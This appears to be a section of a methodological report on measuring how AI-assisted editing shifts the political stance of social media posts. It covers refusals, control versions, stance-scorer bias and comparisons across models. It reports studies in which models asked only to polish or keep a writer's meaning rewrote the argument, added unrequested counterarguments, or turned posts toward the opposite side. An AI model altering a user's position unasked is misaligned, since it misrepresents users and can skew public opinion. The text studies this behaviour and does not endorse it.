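For a population estimate, leaving out refused posts is often correct, because a user whose chatbot refuses may publish the original post, which is not AI-modified and belongs in neither α nor δ. But refusals can unbalance the sample. Suppose it has 400 posts, half on each side, with the shifts from above: 0.10 for posts against gun control and 0.02 for posts in favor. If the model refuses 36 posts, all against gun control, δ falls from 0.060 to 0.056. Weighting by side corrects this if the refused posts would have shifted as much as the others on their side. That isn't a safe assumption, because offensive posts often state extreme positions, which have the furthest to move.

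Partial refusals are harder to catch. Tsirtsis and colleagues set their refusal checker to accept any text that could be a social media post, even a moralizing one. This rule makes sense because a user could publish such a text, but a lecture against the writer's own view will be measured as a large shift in stance.

### Which versions to keep

A corpus needs more than one edited version of each original. The scores below are invented.

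| Version | Average stance score |
|---|---|
| Untouched original | 0.50 |
| Human revision | 0.52 |
| First AI edit | 0.58 |
| Second AI edit, made from the first | 0.59 |

Comparing the AI-edited text with the *untouched original* gives the total effect of the edit, here 0.08. The original has to be exactly the text the model received, because if a researcher strips the hashtags from only one version, their removal will show up as a shift in opinion.

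The *human revision* shows how much of that effect comes from revision itself. Here that is 0.02, which leaves 0.06 for the AI. Whether to subtract the 0.02 depends on what the author would have done without a chatbot. An essay writer would probably have revised by hand, so 0.06 is the better figure. Someone writing a quick post might have published the first draft, in which case the full 0.08 is better. Human revisions of essays, like those Abdulhai and colleagues used, are therefore a better control for essays than for tweets.

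The *second AI edit* shows whether the model keeps shifting the opinion once the text is already in its own style. If every edit moves a post a fifth of the way toward a neutral point, the second edit should add 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064. An increase of only 0.01 contradicts that assumption, but it has two possible explanations. The first edit may have moved the opinion as far as the model will take it, or the scorer may have reacted to the change from human to AI prose, which happens only in the first edit. A large second shift would be easier to interpret, because both versions are AI prose and style could explain little of it.

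When a model revises a text repeatedly, the wording, at least, settles quickly. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine-learning abstracts from 2025 ten times in a row. At default settings, their fitted curve implies that the second revision changed a little under half as much text as the first. By the tenth, the changes were tiny. They did not measure stance. The instruction also matters. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models that paraphrased a text 15 times ended up cycling through a few versions, so a second paraphrase may not settle the wording in the same way.

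A second edit also simulates editing an "original" that AI has already edited. Wu and colleagues found that, under the more deterministic of their two settings, the first revision changed 7.6 percent of the text in abstracts from 2020 and 5.9 percent in those from 2025. The difference is consistent with chatbots having already polished some of the newer abstracts, although the 2020 sample contained only 15 abstracts.

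If no human revisions exist, a plain AI paraphrase can partly replace them, since it changes the wording without being meant to change the argument. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, used one in a study of Reddit conversations about AI models. One language model rewrote the last message another person had sent to a user, and a second model predicted the user's stance from the conversation. On a scale from −1 to 1, paraphrasing the message changed the average prediction by −0.007, while adding new arguments changed it by +0.080. The larger shift therefore came from the new arguments rather than the rewording.

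### Checking that the edits followed their instructions

Human readers have to check a sample of the edited texts, because a stance score won't detect some failures. For example, a model told to fix the grammar may rewrite the argument, or an edit may turn a post about gun control into one about crime.

Zhang and colleagues asked three annotators to judge 60 revised messages from 15 conversations. There were four kinds of revision: the paraphrase, an explanation that addressed the user's concerns, the version with new arguments, and a meme. The annotators saw the whole conversation and the original message, and answered yes or no on three criteria.

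| Criterion | Question | Passed | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy adherence | Does the revision do what its instruction asked? | 92.8% | 86.7% |
| Coherence | Does it fit the conversation? | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Target preservation | Does it keep the same stance target and core argument? | 100% | 100% |

The averages don't show the large differences between instructions. All the paraphrases passed on every criterion, compared with 93.3 percent of the revisions that added arguments, 86.7 percent of the memes and 77.8 percent of the explanations. A corpus with several editing conditions should therefore include pass rates for each one.

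The sample also contains only 60 messages, although three annotators judging each one on three criteria produced 540 judgments. Even if those messages were a random sample, zero failures in 60 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5 percent. In a corpus of 100,000 edits, that rate could mean 5,000 texts about the wrong target.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the revisions preserved meaning, but their criteria tested too little to support that. The instruction to add arguments called for new points that would persuade the user, and a message can keep its target while becoming much more favorable toward it. For a stance corpus, annotators should also answer a fourth question, whether the two versions take the same position equally strongly, without knowing which came first.

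Only some of the edits that fail these checks should be removed. Refusal messages and garbled output can go, because users would not publish them. But if a model rewrites the argument when asked to fix the grammar, real users will get such rewrites too, and some will publish them without noticing. Removing those edits would make δ describe a model that follows instructions more closely than the one people use.

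## Can a stance scorer be trusted on AI-edited text?

A stance scorer can be trusted on AI-edited text only after researchers have tested it on such text. They mostly train and test scorers on text that people wrote, so a scorer may count a chatbot's style as a change of opinion.

In the invented post about background checks, polishing turned "I guess they should run a check" into "I think sellers should run a background check", and the score rose from 0.66 to 0.71. Some of that rise is probably fair, since "I think" commits the writer to more than "I guess" does. But the edit also dropped "yeah" and replaced "gun hater" with "against guns", and neither change affects what law the writer wants. If most supporters of gun control in the scorer's training data wrote in tidy sentences, the tidying alone could have raised the score.

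### How polish moves a score

Embedding classifiers, like the five that Tsirtsis and colleagues combined, compare texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar content and style close together. Embeddings reflect both stance and tone, so if opponents of a policy tend to write angrier posts than supporters, removing the anger from any post moves its embedding closer to those of supporters' posts. Combining several classifiers helps with errors that differ between them, but not with an error they all share.

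In *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Social Media*, He, Tang and Chen (2026) found rewrites that kept a post's meaning but changed its stance label, sometimes only by making the wording calmer or more formal. Both trained classifiers and language-model judges made such errors. The researchers searched for rewrites with this effect, so their results don't measure how often an ordinary edit changes the label.

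A word-list scorer counts the words in a category and divides by the length of the text. A 100-word post with four words from the fairness list scores 4 percent. If an edit cuts the post to 80 words and keeps all four, the score rises to 5 percent, although the post expresses no more concern for fairness. Rewriting also changes which words appear. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati et al.) found that rewritten texts had far fewer pronouns, swear words and fillers such as "yeah" and "um", and more words for positive emotion, sadness and social life.

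A language-model judge scores a text according to written instructions, so in principle it can disregard tone, but a model's ratings can depend on sentence structure. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) asked four open models how strongly they agreed with policy statements, on a scale from 1 to 7, and then reworded the statements without changing their meaning. For example, "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry" became a sentence beginning "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers". Rewording of this kind typically moved the rating by 1.2 points for Gemma-3-4B and 0.6 points for the larger Qwen3-14B, while repeating the same prompt moved it by only about 0.4 and 0.3 points.

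Huang and colleagues also reversed the meaning of the statements, for example by adding "not". In the worst combination of model and rewrite, the rating stayed on the same side in 27 percent of the cases where the model took a clear side on both versions. That would be alarming in a stance judge, which has to catch edits that add or drop a "not".

This evidence is indirect, though, because the models were giving their own opinions. A model that tends to agree with everything would fail this test even if it understood every sentence. Larger models failed less often. A large current model with clear instructions to judge the writer's position is probably steadier than these results suggest, but researchers would still have to test it on edited text.

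### A test on authors with known traits

Sourati and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) measured how well scorers perform on rewritten text. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite texts from before ChatGPT, using 12 prompts in all. The prompts asked for changes such as better grammar, smoother flow or a more formal style, and none asked for a change of content.

The design is strong because the researchers had information about each author that didn't come from the text. They used floor speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, whose party is on record, and Facebook posts by 2,691 people who had filled in a questionnaire on the five moral foundations. Editing a text with a chatbot doesn't change its author's party or questionnaire answers, so the correct label stays the same and any loss of accuracy must come from the rewriting.

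The team trained classifiers on the original texts to predict each trait. For each moral foundation, the classifier predicted whether the author scored high or low. The team then used F1 to compare the classifiers' accuracy on original texts outside the training set with their accuracy on the rewritten versions. F1 combines the share of a group's members that a classifier finds with the share of its labels for that group that are correct, and it equals 1 when every prediction is correct.

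| Trait | F1, original texts | F1, rewritten texts | F1 by chance | Share of the lead over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |

The classifiers for moral values scored only 0.119 better than chance on the original texts, and rewriting removed about half of that lead, lowering their score from 0.640 to 0.578. Classifiers that used OpenAI's embeddings lost less than those that used word frequencies, which fits the idea that embeddings capture more than the exact choice of words. The loss varied more with the prompt than with the rewriting model. The care foundation was an exception, since the classifiers predicted it better from the rewritten texts than from the originals.

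These figures don't apply directly to stance. The Facebook users were not trying to express their score on a loyalty scale, so the classifiers had to rely on faint clues in the wording, which rewriting easily removes. People who post about gun control usually state their position, so a stance scorer has more evidence to use. The three rewriting models are also several generations old, so the loss could be larger or smaller with today's chatbots.

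It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from style. Sourati and colleagues argue that the rewrites kept the meaning of the texts, because 87 percent of the similarity scores between an original and its rewrite were above 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. But two texts can be very similar and still take opposite sides. A related similarity measure cannot detect a reversal such as an added "not", as He and colleagues point out.

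The human check is also inconclusive here. Four members of the team compared 20 originals with their rewrites and rated their similarity 2.97 out of 3 on average. But all 20 came from a Reddit forum for short fiction, where posts seldom contain a political position to preserve. The rewriting may therefore have changed the substance of some speeches and Facebook posts as well as their style.

### Which way do the predictions move?

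The direction of a scorer's errors matters more for δ than its loss of accuracy. If errors toward "in favor" and "against" are equally common, the average shift is unaffected. But Sourati and colleagues found lopsided errors after AI rewriting, with classifiers more often labeling authors as having strong moral concerns (d = 0.61) and as Democrats (d = 1.35).

Cohen's d is an average difference divided by its standard deviation, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Here the standard deviation is across training runs of the classifiers, not across texts, so a d of 1.35 means that the classifiers leaned toward Democrat consistently from run to run. It doesn't mean that the typical Republican speech moved far to the left, and researchers shouldn't convert it into a δ.

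This analysis also has a selection problem. It counts only originals that the classifier labeled correctly, so every label change it counts is a new error. If the classifier mistook a Republican's speech for a Democrat's but labeled the rewrite correctly, the analysis leaves out that change to Republican.

Selecting texts in this way makes *regression to the mean* likely: a group chosen for its scores tends to score closer to the average when measured again. Some of the correct labels were lucky. For example, the classifier may have labeled a Republican senator's text correctly only because it contained a phrase that happened to be common among Republicans in the training data. When rewriting removes that phrase, the classifier mislabels the text.

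In a balanced sample, random labeling errors can cancel out. For example, if a hypothetical test set has 100 speeches from each party and rewriting flips a tenth of the labels at random, about ten labels would flip in each direction and the party totals would stay roughly the same.

| Correctly labeled originals | New errors toward Democrat | New errors toward Republican |
|---|---|---|
| 70 Republican, 70 Democratic | 7 | 7 |
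| 80 Republican, 60 Democratic | 8 | 6 |

When the classifier labels equal numbers of speeches from each party correctly, random label flips don't favor either party. In the second row, the sample still has 100 speeches from each party, but the classifier recognizes Republicans more easily, so random flips look like a shift toward Democrat. A balanced sample therefore prevents a false shift only if the classifier is about equally accurate on both sides and the texts on each side are equally easy to flip.

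The speeches in the real study were balanced by party, which removes the simplest version of the problem. Chance is unlikely to explain the rest, because random flips would make the predictions more even. In the second row of the invented example, the classifier labels 120 of the 200 originals as Republican (80 correctly and 40 incorrectly), and random flips reduce that to 116. Sourati and colleagues found instead that, counting all predictions, correct or not, the texts rewritten by GPT-3.5 produced more lopsided predictions than the originals for every trait, including party.

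The lean toward Democrat is therefore probably a real response to the rewritten text, but it could be a response to style rather than stance. The speeches run from the 1870s to the 2010s, and a chatbot asked to improve an old speech is likely to modernize it. If the Democrats in the sample were on average more recent than the Republicans, a classifier could have learned to associate modern English with Democrats. Either a softer position on taxes or a more modern sentence would then shift the prediction toward Democrat.

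### The same selection in stance studies

Regression to the mean can also distort a paired shift when researchers keep only the posts that the scorer classified correctly, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did. Among posts in favor of the target, this rule keeps those that scored too high by chance and drops some that scored too low. After an edit, the scores that were too high by chance fall slightly. Scores for posts against the target tend to rise for the same reason.

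In the last section's example, editing raised posts against gun control by 0.10 and posts in favor by 0.02. Suppose that fading luck adds 0.02 to the shift on the "against" side and subtracts 0.02 on the other. The measured shifts are then 0.12 and zero. With equal numbers on both sides, the average is still 0.06, which is correct. But in a population where 80 percent of the AI-modified posts are in favor, the estimate becomes

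0.8 × 0.00 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024,

while the true value is 0.036. A third of the effect has disappeared, although the researcher weighted the two sides correctly.

The easiest solution is to assign posts to sides by their human labels and keep those that the scorer gets wrong. If a study needs to drop unclear posts, it can select them with one scorer and measure the shift with another, provided the two don't make the same mistakes. Comparisons between light edits and full rewrites need particular care, because this artefact grows as editing replaces more of the wording that produced the lucky scores.

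### Good accuracy on both versions is not enough

Some scorers do better on AI text than on human text. *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026) tested sentiment scorers on 5,000 Yelp reviews and on paraphrases of them by small versions of two newer models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. A RoBERTa classifier, a language model trained to label text, was more accurate on both models' paraphrases than on the originals. VADER, which works from a word list, was more accurate on most of them. According to the paper, this is because paraphrasing removes a reviewer's quirks and leaves a more typical statement of praise or complaint.

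This contradicts the results on Congress and Facebook less than it seems to. Customers say outright in a Yelp review whether they were happy, so the scorer can work without the writer's quirks. Stance probably falls between sentiment and party, closer to sentiment when a post is explicit and closer to party when it is ironic or relies on shared allusions.

Even so, between 11.5 and 17.7 percent of the reviews received a different label after the paraphrase. The paper describes these changes as mostly corrections, but its count for RoBERTa with the Qwen paraphrases is almost even. Of 573 changed labels, 291 went from wrong to right and 282 from right to wrong, a net gain of 9 correct labels in 5,000 reviews.

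Accuracy also can't show whether the changes would bias δ. If all 291 corrections and all 282 new errors had changed the score from negative to positive, accuracy would still have risen by only 0.2 percentage points, but the share of reviews scored positive would have risen by 11.5 points. If the changes had been split evenly between the two directions, that share would have stayed the same. A study therefore needs to report how often the scorer errs in each direction for each version, because 85 percent accuracy on both versions doesn't show that its δ is sound.

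### Correcting the shift with human labels

To get these error rates, researchers need people to label both the original and the edit in a random sample of pairs. Annotators should see each text on its own, without knowing whether AI edited it. No annotator should label both versions of the same post, because they may repeat their first label to be consistent.

Suppose every post is either in favor or against. Let q be the share of posts that the scorer labels "in favor". The human labels provide two error rates. One is s, the share of posts truly in favor that the scorer labels correctly, and the other is f, the share of posts truly against that it wrongly labels "in favor". If p is the true share in favor, then

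q = p × s + (1 − p) × f, which gives p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Researchers calculate p separately for the original and edited posts, and the corrected δ is the difference between the two values. In this invented example, the scorer detects support more easily after a chatbot has cleaned up the post.

| | Human originals | AI-edited versions |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer's share in favor (q) | 0.500 | 0.585 |
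| Posts in favor, labeled correctly (s) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Posts against, labeled "in favor" (f) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Corrected share in favor (p) | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The uncorrected scores show a shift of 0.085, and the corrected shift is 0.05, so about two fifths of the apparent shift was scorer error.

The edited versions need their own error rates, because correcting them with rates measured on human text can give a worse estimate than not correcting at all. If the researcher had labeled only the originals and used their rates for both columns, the corrected share for the edits would have been (0.585 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.64. The estimated shift would then have been 0.14, which is almost three times the true value and further off than the uncorrected figure.

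With scores between 0 and 1, the correction is simpler. The researcher calculates the scorer's average error on each version, meaning its score minus the human score, and subtracts the difference:

corrected δ = measured δ − (average error on edits − average error on originals).

If the scorer rates originals 0.01 too high and edits 0.03 too high, for example, 0.02 has to come off the measured shift.

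The correction may take more labels than researchers expect. With the error rates in the table and 200 labeled pairs, the corrected shift of 0.05 would have a margin of error of about ±0.12, assuming the scorer's errors on the two versions are unrelated. With 1,000 pairs, the margin would be about ±0.05, and with 5,000 about ±0.02. Scoring another 100,000 posts automatically wouldn't narrow the margin, because the uncertainty comes from estimating the error rates.

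The same human labels can be used to estimate δ without a scorer. If 7 percent of the posts moved into the "in favor" group and 2 percent moved out, 200 labeled pairs would give a shift of 0.05 with a margin of about ±0.04, which is three times as precise as the corrected figure. An automatic scorer is useful when its scores closely follow the changes that people see, or when the study has too many topics and editing conditions for people to label. In the second case, researchers have to assume that error rates from the labeled topics hold for the others.

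It is risky to assume that a stance scorer will be accurate on AI-edited text. Scorers vary in accuracy even on human text. He and colleagues' two trained classifiers were right about 62 and 65 percent of the time on the 2016 Twitter dataset, and about 70 and 74 percent on a dataset of longer *New York Times* comments. The results of Sourati and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy from rewriting also depends on the prompt and the value being measured, so a study with ten editing conditions should label at least some pairs from each one.

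Retraining the scorer on AI-edited posts requires people to label those posts afresh, just as the correction does. If each edited post inherits the label of its original, the scorer learns that editing never changes a position, and δ comes out too small.

Human labels have errors too. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, models rewrote claims after being told to keep the meaning. Annotators judged 81.8 percent of the rewrites consistent with the original. They agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but often disagreed about which claims had changed. Agreement was only 0.25 on the kappa scale, which corrects for chance but gives low values when nearly all answers are the same, and 0.71 on a measure designed for such lopsided answers. Several people should therefore label each text, particularly since the few disputed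 cases may determine δ.

Annotators may also respond to polish without knowing that AI was involved, as the readers in the study by Röttger and colleagues may have done. Whether that is an error depends on the research question. Readers' impressions, whatever their cause, are the right standard for studying how public writing comes across to them, but studying what writers believe requires the writers to rate their own positions.

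## How much does the choice of model matter?

The choice of model greatly affects the size of the measured shift but rarely changes its direction. In the editing experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues, nine models improved the same tweets. The share of edits that turned a post against feminism into one in favor ranged from 17 to 61 percent across the models, but all nine turned far more posts toward feminism than away from it.

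### The two writing tasks

The nine models belong to five families: Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Mistral's Ministral, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT models. They performed two tasks, drafting posts from one-sentence arguments and improving tweets. The tasks covered 13 topics in total, and only abortion appeared in both. The drafting prompts were instructions to turn the argument into a post, help write a post based on it, or rewrite it as a post.

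The standing instruction was to keep the user's voice and meaning and to write posts of two to three sentences. Many of the tweets are shorter than that, so a model could add a sentence of its own without exceeding the limit.

The setup differed slightly between models. For five of them, the researchers started the answer with "Final post:" and let the model continue. The other four reason at length before they answer, so the researchers gave them a formatting rule instead.

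### From a post to an average shift

Each of the five classifiers in the scorer compares a text's embedding with two reference points, the average embedding of the human texts labeled "in favor" and the average of those labeled "against". If the similarities are s₊ and s₋, the score is

x = exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ)).

The constant τ sets how quickly the score approaches 0 or 1 as the two similarities move apart. For example, if the similarities are 0.62 and 0.58 and τ is 0.05 (invented numbers), the score is 0.69. The researchers used 20 held-out texts per side to choose τ and each classifier's weight.

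The score measures how confidently the classifiers place a text on one side, not how strongly the writer feels. For example, a Hillary Clinton supporter asked her to stop sending emails and added a hashtag promising to vote for her anyway. Qwen3-32B kept the joke and the promise but made both more cheerful, and the score rose from 0.718 to 0.984 even though the writer's position hardly changed.

For each edit, the bias is β = y − x, the edited score minus the original score. The regression that Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted to these differences is a mixed-effects model:

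βᵢⱼₖ = μ + γ × sideᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ.

Here i is the post, j is the prompt and k is the repeat. The term uᵢ measures how much more or less post i shifts than other posts under every prompt, vⱼ does the same for each prompt, and eᵢⱼₖ is the remaining variation. The intercept μ is the average shift, so it corresponds to δ. Anyone reusing this model should code the two sides symmetrically, for example as −½ and +½, because with 0 and 1 the intercept would be the average shift for only the side coded 0.

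The researchers fitted the statistical model separately for each topic and language model. They called a shift significant if its 95 percent credible interval excluded zero. According to the fitted model, this interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value.

### Gemma's results by topic

Gemma-3-12b-it produced a significant shift on all six Twitter topics, toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism. The table shows how often its edits changed a text's stance from one side to the other.

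| Task and topic | From in favor to against | From against to in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Improving: feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% |
| Improving: acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% |
| Improving: abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% |
| Improving: Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% |
| Improving: Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Improving: atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% |
| Drafting: abortion | 2.2% | 43.5% |
| Drafting: gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% |
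| Drafting: nuclear energy | 0.5% | 27.3% |
| Drafting: marijuana legalization | 1.3% | 26.0% |
| Drafting: minimum wage | 1.8% | 10.2% |
| Drafting: cloning | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Drafting: school uniforms | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| Drafting: death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% |

A harmless edit can move a post across the midpoint if the original was close to it, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either column alone. A small difference doesn't rule out a shift, though. Posts about Trump crossed about equally often in both directions, but the average score of those that stayed on their side still rose.

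A preference for positive wording explains Gemma's push in favor of both Clinton and Trump better than a political leaning does. Posts against feminism or a politician are often hostile or mocking, and a model asked to make them more engaging may turn the mockery into praise. The same habit would lower support for atheism, because tweets in favor of atheism often attack religion. One tweet said that Jesus wasn't real. Gemma's version called his story inspiring and his impact undeniable, and the score fell from 0.757 to 0.108.

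This explanation is untested. One way to check it would be to collect polite and hostile posts that express the same opinion. If the model is mainly reacting to tone, the polite posts should shift much less.

The scorer may also contribute to the atheism result by treating religious language as opposition to atheism. For example, one person tweeted that they were worried about ending up as a vicar. The larger Gemma model added a request for prayers, which lowered the score from 0.231 to 0.061, although neither version contains an argument about atheism.

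### Nine models on the same texts

The next table compares all nine models on five topics. It shows edits from "in favor" to "against" for atheism and the death penalty, and from "against" to "in favor" for the other three.

| Model | Reasons before answering | Feminism (improving) | Climate change (improving) | Atheism (improving) | Gun control (drafting) | Death penalty (drafting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
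| gemma-3-12b-it | No | 61% | 57% | 19% | 32% | 22% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | No | 51% | 54% | 14% | 15% | 21% |
| Ministral-3-8B | No | 59% | 50% | 19% | 32% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 52% | 47% | 17% | 28% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 42% | 37% | 11% | 22% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 36% | 29% | 8% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 30% | 22% | 5% | 18% | 17% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | Yes | 19% | 15% | 2% | 21% | 11% |
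| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 17% | 19% | 4% | 37% | 13% |

On all three improvement topics in the table, the four models that reason before answering have the lowest rates. Reasoning may help a model notice sarcasm or check that it has kept the writer's position. But these four models come from only two families and received the formatting rule, so we can't tell from the table whether reasoning, model family or the formatting rule explains their low rates. Running the same Qwen3 model with reasoning turned on and off would test the effect of reasoning directly.

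A model's rank on one task is a poor predictor of its rank on another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b changed the fewest posts against feminism but the most arguments against gun control. Model size has no consistent effect. The larger Llama and Gemma models changed sides less often than the smaller ones on every topic in the table, but the larger Qwen model did so more often on all three improvement topics.

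*AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, July 2026), a summary of the research, describes the models as tending to push in similar directions, including against atheism. In the newer results, gpt-5.6-luna is a possible exception. With this model, 1.5 percent of posts in favor of atheism changed sides, compared with 3.6 percent of posts against it. Both percentages are small, but they show no sign of the push against atheism found with Gemma.

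Differences between models are easier to measure than the shift itself. If models A and B edit the same n posts, then

δ(A) − δ(B) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ(A) − yᵢ(B)).

The original scores cancel out in this comparison, so errors in scoring human prose don't affect it if the scorer treats the two models' prose alike. Those errors would remain in each model's δ. The comparison can still be wrong if the scorer gives one model higher scores because of its style.

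### Posts that changed sides

Tsirtsis and colleagues left edits that switched a post's side out of their main analysis, which made the models look more alike than they are. In an invented example, two models each edit 100 posts that start at 0.20. Model A moves 60 of them to the other side, at 0.80, and the remaining 40 to 0.30. Model B moves only 20 to 0.80 and the remaining 80 to 0.30. If the posts that switched sides are left out, both models show the same average shift of 0.10.

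| | Average shift without side changes | Average shift with all edits |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Something similar may have happened with Qwen3-8B. In the main analysis, it showed no significant shift on any Twitter topic except feminism. But it changed 22 percent of the posts that opposed acknowledging climate change to posts in favor, and only 3 percent went the other way. A reader who saw only the main analysis could conclude that this model is safe to use on climate posts.

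The restriction also limits how far a moderate post can move. A post at 0.45 can rise by less than 0.05 before the analysis drops it, but it can fall to zero.

Side changes were more common where the main analysis had already found a significant shift, and most went in the same direction as that shift, so including them didn't change the researchers' conclusions. This supports the reported directions of the shifts but not their reported sizes, so a study that needs δ for a population estimate should publish results both with and without side changes.

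### A check with political instructions

The researchers also tested whether the scorer could detect shifts they caused deliberately. They added one of six political statements, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, to Gemma's standing instruction and compared the results with those from the neutral version. As the statements became more liberal, the shift in favor of Clinton grew and the shift in favor of Trump shrank. On abortion, increasingly conservative statements weakened the shift in favor and eventually reversed it.

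The scorer therefore responds to real changes in political content. But the check can't confirm the size of the shift under the neutral instruction, because all seven conditions produce AI-styled prose. If the scorer rated that style 0.05 too high, all seven results would be 0.05 too high and the trend across them would look the same.

### Stated opinions are a weak guide to edits

Many researchers have surveyed the opinions of language models, and using these surveys to predict how a model edits would save work. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether this is possible by comparing each model's average shift on a topic with the score of the statements the model wrote when asked about that topic.

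They found a moderate positive correlation, which can still leave most of the variation unexplained. With a correlation of 0.4, for example, differences in stated opinion would account for only 16 percent of the variation in editing bias. The comparison also has only 24 points, from four models and six topics. If those points were independent, the 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.4 would run from about 0 to 0.7, but they aren't, because different models tend to state similar opinions on the same topic.

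The prediction can fail, as it did for atheism. The models stated positive opinions about atheism, but their edits tended to make posts less favorable to it. This fits the idea that editing bias partly reflects tone, since a model can write a friendly statement about atheism and still soften a tweet that mocks religion.

The correlation is even less useful for choosing between models than its size suggests. It combines all topics, so it could arise because the models praise feminism and edit posts toward it, but do less of both on other topics. Choosing a model requires knowing whether the one that praises feminism most also shifts posts about it most. A researcher who picks a model with neutral survey answers therefore can't assume its edits will be neutral.

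### Writing from scratch

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models from six families on many more topics. The researchers collected 3,916 writing requests, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues from real chatbot conversations. Combining every request with a neutral, positive and negative form of every issue gave 2.49 million prompts. They tested each model on 636,000 of these, built from a sample of 1,000 requests.

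The prompts contain no human text to edit, so the results are more relevant to AI drafts than to human posts polished by AI. A Llama model classified the stance of each response on a five-point scale from only positive to only negative, and it almost never mistook a positive stance for a negative one or vice versa.

Given neutral prompts, each model gave one kind of response at least half the time on more than 70 percent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues. It was consistently positive or negative on 111 of them and consistently neutral on most of the rest.

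Röttger and colleagues call the models' biases strikingly similar. They measured similarity with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two models divide their responses among the categories in the same way and 1 when their responses share no category. The average divergence was below 0.03 for every pair of models and below 0.01 for pairs from the same model family.

Models could differ enough to matter in a reference corpus and still produce those numbers. If one model wrote in favor of an issue 50 percent of the time and another 70 percent, and both wrote against it the rest of the time, the divergence would be about 0.03. A divergence of 0.01 would correspond to a gap of about 12 percentage points.

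The two Llama 3.1 models appear in both studies. They are almost identical by the measure in IssueBench, but in the editing experiment the smaller model turned 52 percent of the posts opposing feminism into posts supporting it, compared with 42 percent for the larger one. These results are compatible because a gap of this size can fit within a divergence of 0.01.

The models differed most on Chinese politics. Qwen and DeepSeek, both developed in China, often gave neutral responses about internet restrictions there, while the other models leaned negative. The two Chinese models also wrote mostly positively about China's political system. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) found that a model's origin also helps predict how its bias varies on US governance and foreign policy. A corpus on such topics needs models from more than one country if the population it represents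 uses them.

The positive and negative prompts are closer to editing, because the user has already chosen a side. Models usually complied, but less reliably when the request went against their default. The more often a model wrote only positive texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote only negative ones on request (correlation −0.58). This matches the editing results, where posts on one side of a topic changed far more often than posts on the other.

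Models also added unrequested counterarguments. When asked for a positive text, DeepSeek-v3 did this most of the time on 98 of the 212 issues, compared with 46 for the smaller Llama model. These counterarguments would pull the score of a supportive draft toward the middle, whereas many of the edited tweets became more one-sided. Length may explain part of the difference, since an essay has more room for a counterargument than a two-sentence post.

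### Successive versions of the same model

Neither study compares successive versions of a model on the same texts. Tsirtsis and colleagues paired models from the same family that differ mainly in size, and OpenAI's two models belong to separate product lines. Röttger and colleagues tested eight models in November 2024 and two in July 2025, but the later two come from different families. So similarity between families is no evidence that a new version will edit like the one it replaces.

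The model version clearly matters for α, as Liang and colleagues showed by testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. There is reason to expect δ to differ between versions too. Röttger and colleagues point out that any decision in a model's development can affect its stance, including training for goals as uncontroversial as truthfulness, and developers change this training between releases.

Researchers could easily compare two versions of a model by giving both the same original posts and instructions, scoring the edited posts, and averaging the difference in scores across posts. In an invented example, if those differences had a standard deviation of 0.15, 400 posts would give a margin of error of about ±0.015. Researchers should also run the old version twice, on different dates. If the two sets of outputs differ by more than chance would explain, the company may have changed the model without changing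 its name.

### Choosing and recording models

The models in the corpus should be the ones people used when they wrote the texts under study. A model released in 2026 can't have edited a post from 2024. But release dates alone aren't enough to identify the right models, because people and built-in writing tools may keep using an older version for months after its successor appears.

If the AI-modified texts came from several models, each model's δ needs a weight equal to that model's share of those texts, just as each group of originals does. In the feminism results, for a sample balanced between the two sides, gemma-3-12b-it's edits would raise the share of posts in favor by half the difference between its two rates, or (0.608 − 0.004) / 2 = 0.30. For gpt-5.6-luna, the increase would be 0.09. Weighting the two models equally gives a δ of 0.20, but if gpt-5.6-luna had edited 80 percent of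 the AI-modified posts, the correct δ would be 0.13.

Changes in these weights can look like changes in public opinion. Suppose AI edits 20 percent of posts and all users switch from Gemma to gpt-5.6-luna. The contribution of AI editing would fall from 0.060 to 0.018, so the average post would become less favorable to feminism even though nobody had changed their mind. A study that covers several years therefore needs separate weights for each period.

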